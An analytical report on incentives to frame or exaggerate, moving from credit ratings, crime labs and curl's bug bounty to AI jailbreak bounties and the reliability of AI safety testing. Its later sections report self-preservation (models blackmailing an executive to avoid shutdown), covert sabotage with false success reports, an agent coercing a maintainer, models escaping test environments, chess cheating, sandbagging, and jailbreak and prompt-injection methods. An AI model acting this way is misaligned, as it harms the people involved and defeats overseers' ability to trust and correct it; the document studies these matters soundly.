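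But the other two agencies soon moved in the same direction. *Standard & Poor's Cuts Hannover RE Ratings* (ProgramBusiness, 2003) reports that S&P lowered its ratings of the company's subordinated debt by one step in April 2003, partly because of the same money owed by other reinsurers. A.M. Best cut its rating from A+ to A in October because it doubted that earnings would improve enough to support the higher grade, according to *Best Downgrades Hannover Re, HDI* (Claims Journal, 2003). So Moody's had not invented the weakness. Its rating remains suspicious because it was so far below the others, but a stricter method or a lack of private information could explain that as well as pressure could.

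*The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia, 2014) shows why it is hard to settle such a case from the ratings alone. In its model, investors know that agencies are tempted to inflate the ratings of companies that pay them. Publishing a harsh rating of a company that has not paid makes an agency look tough, which improves its reputation. The agency therefore gains by carrying out its threat to rate such companies harshly, and it can charge higher fees because companies believe the threat.

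Sound companies then pay for their ratings, and only weak ones receive unsolicited ratings. Those ratings are lower on average, but not lower than the companies deserve. Suppose an agency covers 100 companies, 60 of them sound. If all 60 pay for fear of a bad rating, only the 40 weak companies receive unsolicited ratings. A researcher who compared the ratings with later bankruptcies would find no bias, although 60 companies had paid higher fees out of fear. Investors may benefit, because under some conditions the practice leads agencies to apply stricter standards.

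Hannover Re does not fit this pattern easily. Once everyone understands the threat, no sound company should end up refusing to pay and taking the bad rating. Perhaps the company was weaker than it believed, or perhaps it thought two good ratings would protect it from a bad third one.

Most companies in Hannover Re's position would have had less to gain from a public quarrel. Those that gave in and paid have little reason to say so, and those that plainly deserved their low ratings would get little sympathy. The disputes that reach the newspapers therefore probably overrepresent large companies with better ratings from other agencies. Hannover Re criticised Moody's again in October 2003, despite an improved outlook. Insurance Insider's *Moody's withdraws Hannover ratings* reports that Moody's ended its unsolicited coverage by affirming its rating and withdrawing it at the same time. The claim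 that Moody's used the ratings as a means of pressure remains an allegation.

### Crime laboratories paid on conviction

Some state laws in the US give crime laboratories a financial incentive to help convict defendants. In a passage quoted by Reason from their 2013 paper *The Criminal Justice System Creates Incentives for False Convictions*, Roger Koppl and Meghan Sacks report that at least 14 states require public crime laboratories to get part of their funding from fees that defendants pay only if they are convicted.

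The Acadiana Crime Laboratory in Louisiana received $10 for each speeding conviction and $50 for each conviction for drunk driving or drugs. Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Crime Labs Paid For Convictions* (2013) repeats a quotation in which Ray Wickenheiser says that court costs were the laboratory's only stable source of funding. The speeding money should not affect its work, since no laboratory test decides whether a driver was speeding. The money from drunk driving and drug convictions could, because the laboratory's own result may decide those cases.

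Even there, $50 is a weak motive for deliberate fraud. If the authorities caught only one false result in a hundred, Polinsky and Shavell's rule implies that a penalty of about $5,000 would make lying unprofitable. An analyst who could lose her career risks far more than that, and the fee goes to the laboratory, not to her.

Koppl and Sacks argue that errors need not be wilful. Truthdig's *Incentives Often Skew Justice in the American Courts, Study Finds* gives the example of a fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed and may therefore give too much weight to signs of a match. A laboratory that depends on convictions might similarly be slow to replace an instrument that reads a little high, and its staff might sincerely deny that money had influenced them.

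The Massachusetts laboratory chemist Annie Dookhan pleaded guilty in 2013 after falsifying drug tests, which called about 40,000 convictions into question. *Jurors Beware*, an article that warns against conviction fees, links her conduct to friendly attention from prosecutors rather than to fees. Her case shows that a forensic scientist can frame people for years without anyone noticing, but not that this happens more often in laboratories with conviction fees.

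Koppl and Sacks called for more research on such incentives. Researchers should be able to measure the effect of fees on test results by sending identical blood samples, disguised as ordinary cases, to laboratories with and without conviction fees. They could also look at readings close to the legal alcohol limit, where a small error changes the verdict. If fees bias the results, laboratories that receive them should report unusually many readings just above the limit and unusually few just below it.

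A state could pay its laboratories the same amount for every test, whatever the result. Taxpayers, rather than convicted defendants, would then cover the cost, which may be why legislators have preferred fees charged on conviction.

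## Bounties for reporting flaws in software and AI models

Many software companies run bug bounties, in which they invite outside researchers to look for security flaws in their products and pay those who find one. Because each report is about the company's own product, the company can test the claim before paying. By contrast, when a crime laboratory earns a fee for each conviction, the people it reports on can seldom check its work.

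### From report to payment

A company first publishes the scope of its bounty, which is the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. The next steps vary by company. One well-documented example is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, which offered bounties from 2019 until early 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

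A researcher sends a report to curl through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Only the researcher and curl's seven-person security team can see it. The team asks questions and tries to reproduce the flaw by running any code the researcher has supplied to trigger it. If the flaw is real, the team agrees with the researcher on its severity (low, medium, high or critical) and writes a fix. curl then publishes the flaw under a number from CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

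Bounties usually rise with severity. curl paid over $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to The Stack, or roughly $1,150 each.

Researchers can abuse this system by sending worthless reports in the hope of payment, exaggerating the severity of a flaw, or threatening to publish a flaw unless the company pays. Such a threat differs from framing because the flaw is usually real. A company has much less to fear from an invented flaw if it can show that the flaw does not exist.

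### Invented reports at curl

In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg critiqued an AI-written report. It attributed the supposed flaw to a function that does not exist. It also included fictitious output from a debugger (a tool for examining a running program) and fictitious processor register contents from a crash that does not happen.

Stenberg (2025) reported in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July 2025 about 20 per cent of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

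The people who sent these reports may not have been lying. Someone who can't read the code can't tell whether a flaw reported by an AI model is real, and may send the report on the chance that it is. If one such report in 200 earns $1,150, the average report earns $5.75, which is too little for a day's work but more than enough for a few minutes with a chatbot.

Reproducing the reported flaws protected curl's money, but the maintainers still had to read every report. In his talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings for $315, or about 9 cents each. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

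Polinsky and Shavell's limit on safe rewards depends on a fine for false reports, and curl had no effective penalty for them. According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg tried banning offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also asked researchers to disclose any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped a little. A refundable deposit might work better, although a company that kept the deposits on rejected reports would have a reason to reject good ones.

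curl shut down its bounty on 1 February 2026. Google has also paused a bounty for open source software because of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to ITPro. The table compares curl's reports before and after its decision, using figures from Stenberg's 2025 post and from *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

| | Early July 2025, with a bounty | April 2026, without one |
|---|---|---|
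| Number of reports | About two a week so far that year | About double the rate for 2025 as a whole |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | About 5% | 15–16% |
| AI slop | About 20% | No longer a problem |

The share of reports that described genuine vulnerabilities had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above it. If the 5 per cent rate held for all of 2025, researchers were now reporting about 31 real vulnerabilities for every five they had reported before. But they were also submitting about 169 reports that did not describe a vulnerability for every 95 before, though more of these now identified ordinary bugs.

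Improvements in AI tools around the time the bounty ended probably explain much of the change. When Stenberg asked other open source projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of these projects stopped paying bounties that winter. Ending the bounty may still have driven away people who were only gambling on a payment.

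It did not reduce the workload. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because its team was exhausted, according to LINUX.ORG.RU's *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Researchers with real findings had to wait until August to submit them. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October that about ten new reports were arriving each day. Some researchers presumably want the public credit for a CVE, which is also a kind of reward.

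### Exaggerated severity

According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's team could quickly rate more than 90 per cent of submissions over the last few years below "high". Stenberg adds that researchers almost never understate a problem. Honest mistakes should sometimes understate severity, so researchers seem to exaggerate to get more money or credit.

But a report can overstate a flaw even when nobody is paying for the report. In autumn 2026, curl enrolled in a free service from the AI company Anthropic that scans open source code for vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes receiving a single email that announced 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

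curl's maintainers confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The last finding had the problem backwards, and the fix it recommended would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Anthropic had no bounty to gain, though it does benefit from a reputation for finding flaws. A simpler explanation is that AI models are still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. Stenberg makes that criticism in *ignore the slop* (2026) and says that human reporters have the same weakness.

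Code that reproduces a flaw does not by itself prevent exaggeration, since the findings came with such code. It can show that a program misbehaves, but not that an attacker could exploit the misbehavior. Stenberg complains of AI-written reports of flaws that appear only after a bizarre sequence of commands that nobody is likely to use.

A company that rates the flaws in its own product is tempted to rate them too low, because a lower rating saves it money and embarrassment. The CVE system's appeals process gives researchers some protection against this. If curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will. Since 26 October 2026, curl has also asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, mainly to share the work of assessing them. Outsiders can now see how curl's team rates these flaws, and nobody can demand money to keep one secret.

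### Uber's payment for silence

In October 2016 hackers found the keys to Uber's cloud storage and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and some of his colleagues tracked the hackers down and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as research under Uber's bounty programme. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and they agreed to delete the data, but nobody told the FTC about the breach.

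Uber's new chief executive discovered the truth in 2017, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. A jury later convicted Sullivan of obstruction of justice and of concealing a felony. He argued on appeal that the agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. Writing for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) rejected this argument because the hackers needed permission at the time they got in. The court affirmed the conviction in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case that November. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) records that the justices refused to review the case on 29 June 2026.

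McKeown thought that letting companies grant permission after the fact could encourage extortion. Hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to make the theft legal. Companies could abuse such a rule too, by withdrawing an honest researcher's permission after she had done the work, which might make her a criminal.

In the economists' terms, Uber's payment was closer to bribery than to extortion, because it kept the FTC from learning something true and unfavourable. A penalty for false reports would not have prevented it, since the hackers had taken the data. Requiring prompt disclosure is a better remedy, because a company that has to announce every breach gains much less from hackers' silence, although they can still threaten to publish the stolen data.

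### What AI developers pay for

AI developers have adapted bug bounties to cover jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards and, for example, explain how to make a weapon. A universal jailbreak works consistently across many topics or questions.

OpenAI runs a private bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without setting off the company's moderation. In July 2026 OpenAI raised the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. It says it may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 programme covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

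In March, OpenAI (2026) introduced a public Safety Bug Bounty. It covers such problems as text on a web page that hijacks an AI agent and makes it leak the user's private information. Such an attack has to work at least half the time to qualify. The program excludes jailbreaks. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a serious problem that they can reproduce consistently, but SecurityWeek notes that OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

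Anthropic at first offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in an invitation-only programme with HackerOne. It later offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks that defeated safeguards it had not yet released. In the later programme, Anthropic was most interested in jailbreaks that could help people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing safeguards before release lets the company fix flaws before anyone can use them to do harm.

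These rules make most false claims unprofitable. A transcript of a dangerous conversation is soft evidence because anyone could make one up. A working prompt is closer to hard evidence because a researcher can hide it but cannot fake its effect when the company tries it. Fixed questions also make it harder to exaggerate, because the company has decided in advance what counts as success.

In June 2026, a researcher publicly shared what were supposed to be dangerous outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic concluded some of them had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A bounty that required a working prompt would have paid nothing for the outputs that came from elsewhere. But Anthropic was judging a claim against itself, and readers largely had to take its word.

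### Where reproduction is difficult

A crash in curl usually happens every time someone runs the code that triggers it, but an AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt gets a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts, a researcher who tries it 300 times will have about three genuine transcripts of dangerous answers and can leave out the other 297.

Setting a minimum success rate deals with this, as long as the company runs enough tests. Suppose it tries each attack ten times and pays if at least five attempts succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 30 per cent will pass about 15 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent will fail about 17 per cent of the time. With a hundred attempts, both mistakes become rare. Developers also update their models, so the company has to run the tests on the version the researcher used.

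The danger itself is harder to reproduce. A company can check whether its model answers a question about a pathogen, but it can't safely check whether the answer would help someone cause an outbreak. It has to rely on expert judgement, and experts may disagree.

They did disagree about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 in 2026. The technique was as simple as asking the model to "fix this code", according to Fortune (2026). The jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut off both models for all users.

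Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to examine the research, agreed that the jailbreak was easy but argued that Fable 5's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk. CyberScoop reports that the researchers had tested the models on open source code with known vulnerabilities, and that some experts thought the researchers had not shown access to dangerous new capabilities. A model may have already seen a known flaw described, so finding one is weaker evidence of danger than finding a new flaw.

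Nothing in these accounts suggests that the researchers invented anything. The dispute was over how much the finding mattered, which reproducing it could not settle. By early July the government had lifted the controls, and Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. According to Quartz (2026), the ratings would depend on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy the jailbreak is to discover. Anthropic also planned a HackerOne programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

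Anthropic has published an early draft of the rating system. It would give researchers and companies a shared standard, but scoring the capability a model adds requires working out what an attacker could have done without it. The companies drafting the standard also have an interest in low scores for their own models.

Current AI bounties protect developers from false claims better than they protect researchers who make true ones. OpenAI decides whether a biology jailbreak fully or partly succeeded, and a researcher who disagrees can't show her evidence to anyone else without breaking her confidentiality agreement. An independent referee could rerun the prompt and rule on the result.

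Letting researchers publish jailbreaks after a fixed delay would put more pressure on the company to be fair, but it would be riskier than publishing a flaw in curl. Once users have installed curl's fix, the old flaw is of little use to an attacker, whereas a jailbreak that one developer has blocked may still work on another company's model.

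## Whether testers of advanced AI models gain by overstating danger

A researcher who claims a bounty for a jailbreak can give the developer the prompt to try. Other tests address broader questions that no single prompt can settle, such as whether a model would deceive its operators or help a novice make a weapon. The answers depend partly on the tester's judgement, so it matters who pays the tester and who decides whether to publish the results.

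### Who tests the models and who pays

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about the safety of new models, and found that developers had run 68 per cent of the evaluations internally. There were few outside testers, several developers used the same ones, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

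Some outside testers belong to governments. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British institute has built one of the world's largest teams for this work since November 2023. Others are companies or nonprofits. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies give it a lot of free access to their models. UK AISI is one of METR's funders.

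OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and that some decline. It says payment never depends on the results.

The developer usually controls access to a model, whoever pays for the testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has also called the limits on outside evaluators' access significant. These limits matter most before a model's release, when nobody else can repeat the test. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* gives an example from 2026, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz writes that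 nobody outside those companies could have discovered or verified this.

OpenAI approves what its assessors publish, and says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract it has quoted counts anything an unreleased model produces as OpenAI's confidential information, so an assessor under that contract who finds something alarming needs written permission to show the evidence.

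METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies could not veto the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But until a company approved the release of its private information, it could have left the project without the public being told. The companies could also remove such information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

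### Reasons to understate and to overstate

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. It did not push back on many of the redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out such claims is good practice if a tester applies the same standard to flattering ones, but a tester who depends on access has a reason to be stricter with the unflattering ones.

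Testers also have reasons to overstate danger. Donors who give because they fear AI may lose interest in a tester that keeps finding nothing. A company that sells safety testing gets more customers when people are worried. An alarming result is more likely to make the news than a reassuring one, and a researcher who becomes known for it may get a better job.

These pressures don't seem to have made METR simply alarmist. In its 2026 report, METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments very hard to stop. A tester who only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to include the second conclusion.

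A tester's investments can give it a reason to understate danger or to overstate it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, notes that many experts own shares in the companies they might audit, which gives them a reason to go easy on those companies and perhaps to be hard on rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that also tests AI capabilities, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It would lose money if a frightening report lowered the price of all these stocks. But a report that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers also advertises the model, so exaggerating its abilities might raise stock prices. For the same reason, a developer may not always object when a tester exaggerates.

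### When a false finding pays

Suppose a tester would gain $100,000 in new funding by reporting a dangerous capability that a model doesn't have. If someone exposes the false finding, the tester loses that funding and another $200,000 in future work. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the tester keeps $100,000 four times in five and loses $200,000 one time in five, for an average gain of $40,000. With a 50 per cent chance, the tester loses an average of $50,000. The tester breaks even on average when the chance of exposure is one in three.

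The table adds two variations. In one, the tester makes the $100,000 by betting against the developer's shares before publishing, which would require a $5 million bet and a 2 per cent fall in the share price. The tester can close the bet within days and keep the profit even if the truth comes out later, unless a court takes it away. In the other, the tester is a newcomer with only $20,000 of future work to lose.

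| Average result of a false finding | 20% chance of exposure | 50% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Established tester, paid in funding | Gains $40,000 | Loses $50,000 |
| Established tester, paid by trading | Gains $60,000 | Breaks even |
| Newcomer, paid in funding | Gains $76,000 | Gains $40,000 |

A well-known tester therefore has less to gain from lying than an unknown one. But it may also be less likely to be caught, because developers are more likely to give it early access to models that nobody else can examine.

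Dependence on the developer changes these figures too. Suppose any alarming report, true or false, costs the established tester $50,000 in lost access. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a false finding now loses $10,000 on average, which discourages fabrication, while a true one that brings in $100,000 of funding still gains $50,000. But a true finding that would bring in only $30,000 now costs the tester $20,000, so testers in this position may leave out modest dangers and report only dramatic ones.

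With the same figures, extortion could earn the established tester far more than publishing. If a false finding would cost the developer $1 million unless someone exposed it, the developer would lose $800,000 on average by refusing to pay. The tester would make only $40,000 on average by publishing, so almost any payment between those amounts would leave both better off.

### Lying, exaggerating and getting it wrong

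A finding can overstate danger even if nobody lied. The four cases below need different remedies, and a critic who shows that one occurred has not shown that the others did.

| | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The tester writes a transcript that the model never produced | The developer's logs, or many attempts to reproduce it |
| Exaggeration | The model did something once in 100 runs, and the tester reports only that run | The other 99 runs |
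| Weak method | The tester tells a model to hide its abilities, then reports that it hides its abilities | A comparison with a model that received no such instruction |
| Honest error | A grader mistakes an ordinary bug for sabotage | A second grader who doesn't know the first one's answer |

OpenAI lets some testers work under an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. This can protect a tester's methods from the company, but the company may then have no logs to disprove a fabricated transcript.

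Only fabrication and deliberate exaggeration correspond to framing. Fabrication is probably riskier for the tester, because someone who invents a transcript can be caught lying, while someone who exaggerates what a real transcript shows can usually say it was a matter of interpretation. A tester tempted by a reward is therefore more likely to exaggerate than to fabricate.

### Evidence of scheming

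In the 1960s and 1970s several researchers thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show the same with a chimpanzee named Nim, but he recorded every session and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published his results.

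*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warned that research on AI "scheming" was repeating these mistakes. A model schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The paper came from UK AISI, which tests models itself and might be expected to benefit from alarm about AI.

One example is the famous story in which OpenAI's GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The model may really have lied, but the retelling exaggerates how much it did by itself.

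Other examples concern method. In one study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8 per cent. But the study also counted some unexpected moves as cheating, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it may simply have played badly.

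In a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this could just show that models follow instructions. They also suggest testing whether a frightening story makes an ordinary result look worse. A model may waver when it has conflicting instructions about whether to shut down, as it may when it has conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, but only the shutdown case gets news coverage.

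Summerfield and colleagues think most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and that this worry can make them read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They don't accuse anyone of dishonesty. Much of the work came from a small, close-knit group who expected very powerful AI soon. Some of these researchers were careful to call their results preliminary, but others then cited them as if they were firm.

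One objection the paper answers is that scheming could be so disastrous that people should act on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply that scientists should not let the importance of a conclusion affect how they judge the evidence for it. Both points can be right, because a developer may sensibly delay a release over a 5 per cent chance of disaster but can only make that decision well if the tester reports 5 per cent and not 50.

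"Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper, compares research on AI scheming to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. It concedes that AI improves quickly and apes don't, and its criticism applies to the evidence available in mid-2025. In 2026, developers disclosed that models had broken into the systems of real organisations, which is harder to explain away as role-play. The break-ins don't by themselves show that the models were scheming, since a model can break into a system while single-mindedly pursuing the task it was given.

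### The blackmail tests

The best-known dispute over a contrived test concerns an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025. A model working for a fictional company learned that it might be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time, and that the lowest rate among the leading models was 79 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1. In a separate scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

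David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the researchers of chasing headlines. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said they had to revise the prompt more than 200 times to get the result, and that blackmail was the model's only logical choice in the situation they had created.

Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, had already described the revisions. A forum discussion titled *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes him as saying that it took hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and that he was shocked when the same prompts worked on every other leading model.

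Whether the revisions matter depends on what the researchers claim. If a model blackmails someone by chance in 1 per cent of runs, researchers who try 200 prompts once each have an 87 per cent chance of seeing blackmail at least once, so a single transcript found this way would mean very little. But chance results from trying many prompts can't explain a rate of 96 per cent. The prompts also worked on models that the researchers hadn't used to develop them, which is good evidence that they had found more than a quirk of Claude.

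Sacks was right that the scenario was artificial. That doesn't make the result false, but the revisions do prevent any estimate of how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Searching for a situation in which a model misbehaves can show that one exists, but not how often it will arise. In the same way, an engineer who loads a bridge until it breaks learns how much it can carry, but not how often lorries that heavy will cross it.

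The study also gives little support to the claim that Anthropic exaggerates danger for commercial reasons, since its own model tied for the worst score. A company trying to frighten customers away from its competitors would have preferred a different result, though Anthropic may have gained a reputation for candour.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a later study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), raises that question more sharply. Lynch did the work as part of an Anthropic fellowship, and his co-authors included people from Anthropic and UK AISI. They tested models from several developers in new simulations. In one, a model worked on a research project at an AI company and had objected to an experiment that its managers then approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting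 that everything had gone well. A model from Moonshot AI acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs.

A study backed by Anthropic made a competitor's model look the worst. The researchers developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so it may have worked unusually well on those two models. But Opus 4.5 did nothing covert, although it openly interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs.

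Lynch and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models. They say they were deliberately looking for failures, and that a low score may only mean they hadn't found the right scenario for that model. With only twenty runs, a measured rate of 55 per cent is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts from this simulation, and their testing tool is open source, so Google or anyone else can challenge the finding.

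They also mention an incident outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One incident isn't enough to show how common such behaviour is, but it makes the coercion seen in simulations seem less far-fetched. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the blackmail found in the original tests.

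None of these disputes involves a demand for money, and none of the critics has shown that a tester knowingly invented a result. The closest case to framing may be a set of outputs attributed to Fable 5 that Anthropic said came from elsewhere, but the attribution could have been a mistake. These disputes are not strong evidence that extortion or framing never happens, because successful extortion rarely leaves a record and the non-disclosure agreements that honest testers sign would also keep a corrupt deal secret.

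### How often auditors accuse harmless models

Honest errors are easier to measure, because researchers can give auditors a mix of guilty and harmless cases without telling them which are which. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors estimated the probability that each of 104 research assignments contained sabotage. The table shows how many assignments they would have flagged at different levels of confidence.

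| Flag if the auditor's estimate is at least | Sabotaged assignments flagged (of 55) | Harmless assignments flagged (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 | 36 |
| 50% | 30 | 17 |
| 70% | 12 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 0 |

At the 50 per cent level, auditors caught 55 per cent of the sabotage and flagged 35 per cent of the harmless work. The consequences are worse if sabotage is rare. Let *p* be the share of assignments that contain sabotage, *t* the share of those that auditors flag, and *f* the share of harmless assignments that they flag. The chance that a flagged assignment really contains sabotage is

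*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 of 10,000 assignments contained sabotage, auditors with these error rates would correctly flag about 55 of those and wrongly flag about 3,435 harmless ones, so only 1.6 per cent of their accusations would be right. This is an illustration rather than a prediction, because real auditors who knew that sabotage was rare would probably be more cautious.

Requiring 90 per cent confidence would have avoided all the false accusations in the experiment, but it would have caught only two of the 55 sabotaged assignments. The true rate of false accusations at that threshold could still be as high as about 6 per cent, because the experiment included only 49 harmless cases.

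Auditors have also made this kind of mistake about whole models. Taylor and Bloom, summarising the 2025 paper *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest in which one team prepared five models, two of which hid their abilities, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work, the auditors were more than 90 per cent confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. They thought the only model fit to release was one of the two real sandbaggers.

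The auditors then got permission to train the models further, which can bring out hidden abilities. They caught one sandbagger and cleared one harmless model, but still wrongly accused the other two. This was partly because a harmless model may also improve with training if earlier testing hadn't drawn out its full ability, and that improvement can look the same as evidence of sandbagging.

The team that prepared the models also tried to confuse the auditors by giving some models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. These habits set off probes meant to detect deception inside the model. According to UK AISI, whose staff took part, the false alarms undermined the auditors' confidence in the probes. The auditors were short of time, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. But the auditors had no reward for making accusations, so the contest shows how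 wrong a well-meaning tester can be.

Anthropic had better results with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a researcher examine five models with the help of an automated auditor. Three of the models sabotaged Anthropic's work and had not been trained to hide it. The researcher identified all three within two hours and accused neither of the two harmless models, although both had raised some suspicions. The automated auditor alone found only one saboteur.

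Treutlein and colleagues also had an AI model grade the responses in two ways. When asked to look for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the harmless models. When asked to look for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, it found none. A tester who wanted an alarming number could therefore get one from the same transcripts by choosing the looser definition.

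Testers can also overstate danger by repeating only the tests that give reassuring results, though each repetition looks like diligence. Suppose a test wrongly flags one harmless model in ten. A tester who publishes every alarm immediately, but repeats the test up to two more times when the result is reassuring, will flag 27 per cent of harmless models.

Some of the standard ways of measuring auditors can't detect a bias towards overstating danger. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each has one of 14 hidden faults, such as secretly favouring a particular country, and denies it when asked. Researchers can use these models to measure how often an auditor finds the right fault, but they would also need harmless models to measure how often an auditor accuses a model that has no fault.

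### What the proposed rules would reward

In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Most proposals for reform try to make testers less dependent on developers, but they do less to address testers who gain by raising false alarms.

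*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest, a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it has audited, and limits on the other services an auditor may sell. These limits would help prevent exaggeration as well as leniency, because an auditor who also sells security repairs gains by finding things to repair.

The proposal does not exclude everyone with shares in AI companies, because that might leave too few qualified auditors. It also cites AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and other conflicts of interest. With these disclosures, readers can discount a suspicious finding, but they still won't know whether it is true.

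*Frontier AI Auditing* relies partly on reputation to deter poor work, since an auditor known for it would have little to sell. But auditors can also be known for toughness, which outsiders may find hard to distinguish from accuracy. In Fulghieri and colleagues' model of credit ratings, an agency gains by being harsh to companies that have not paid it.

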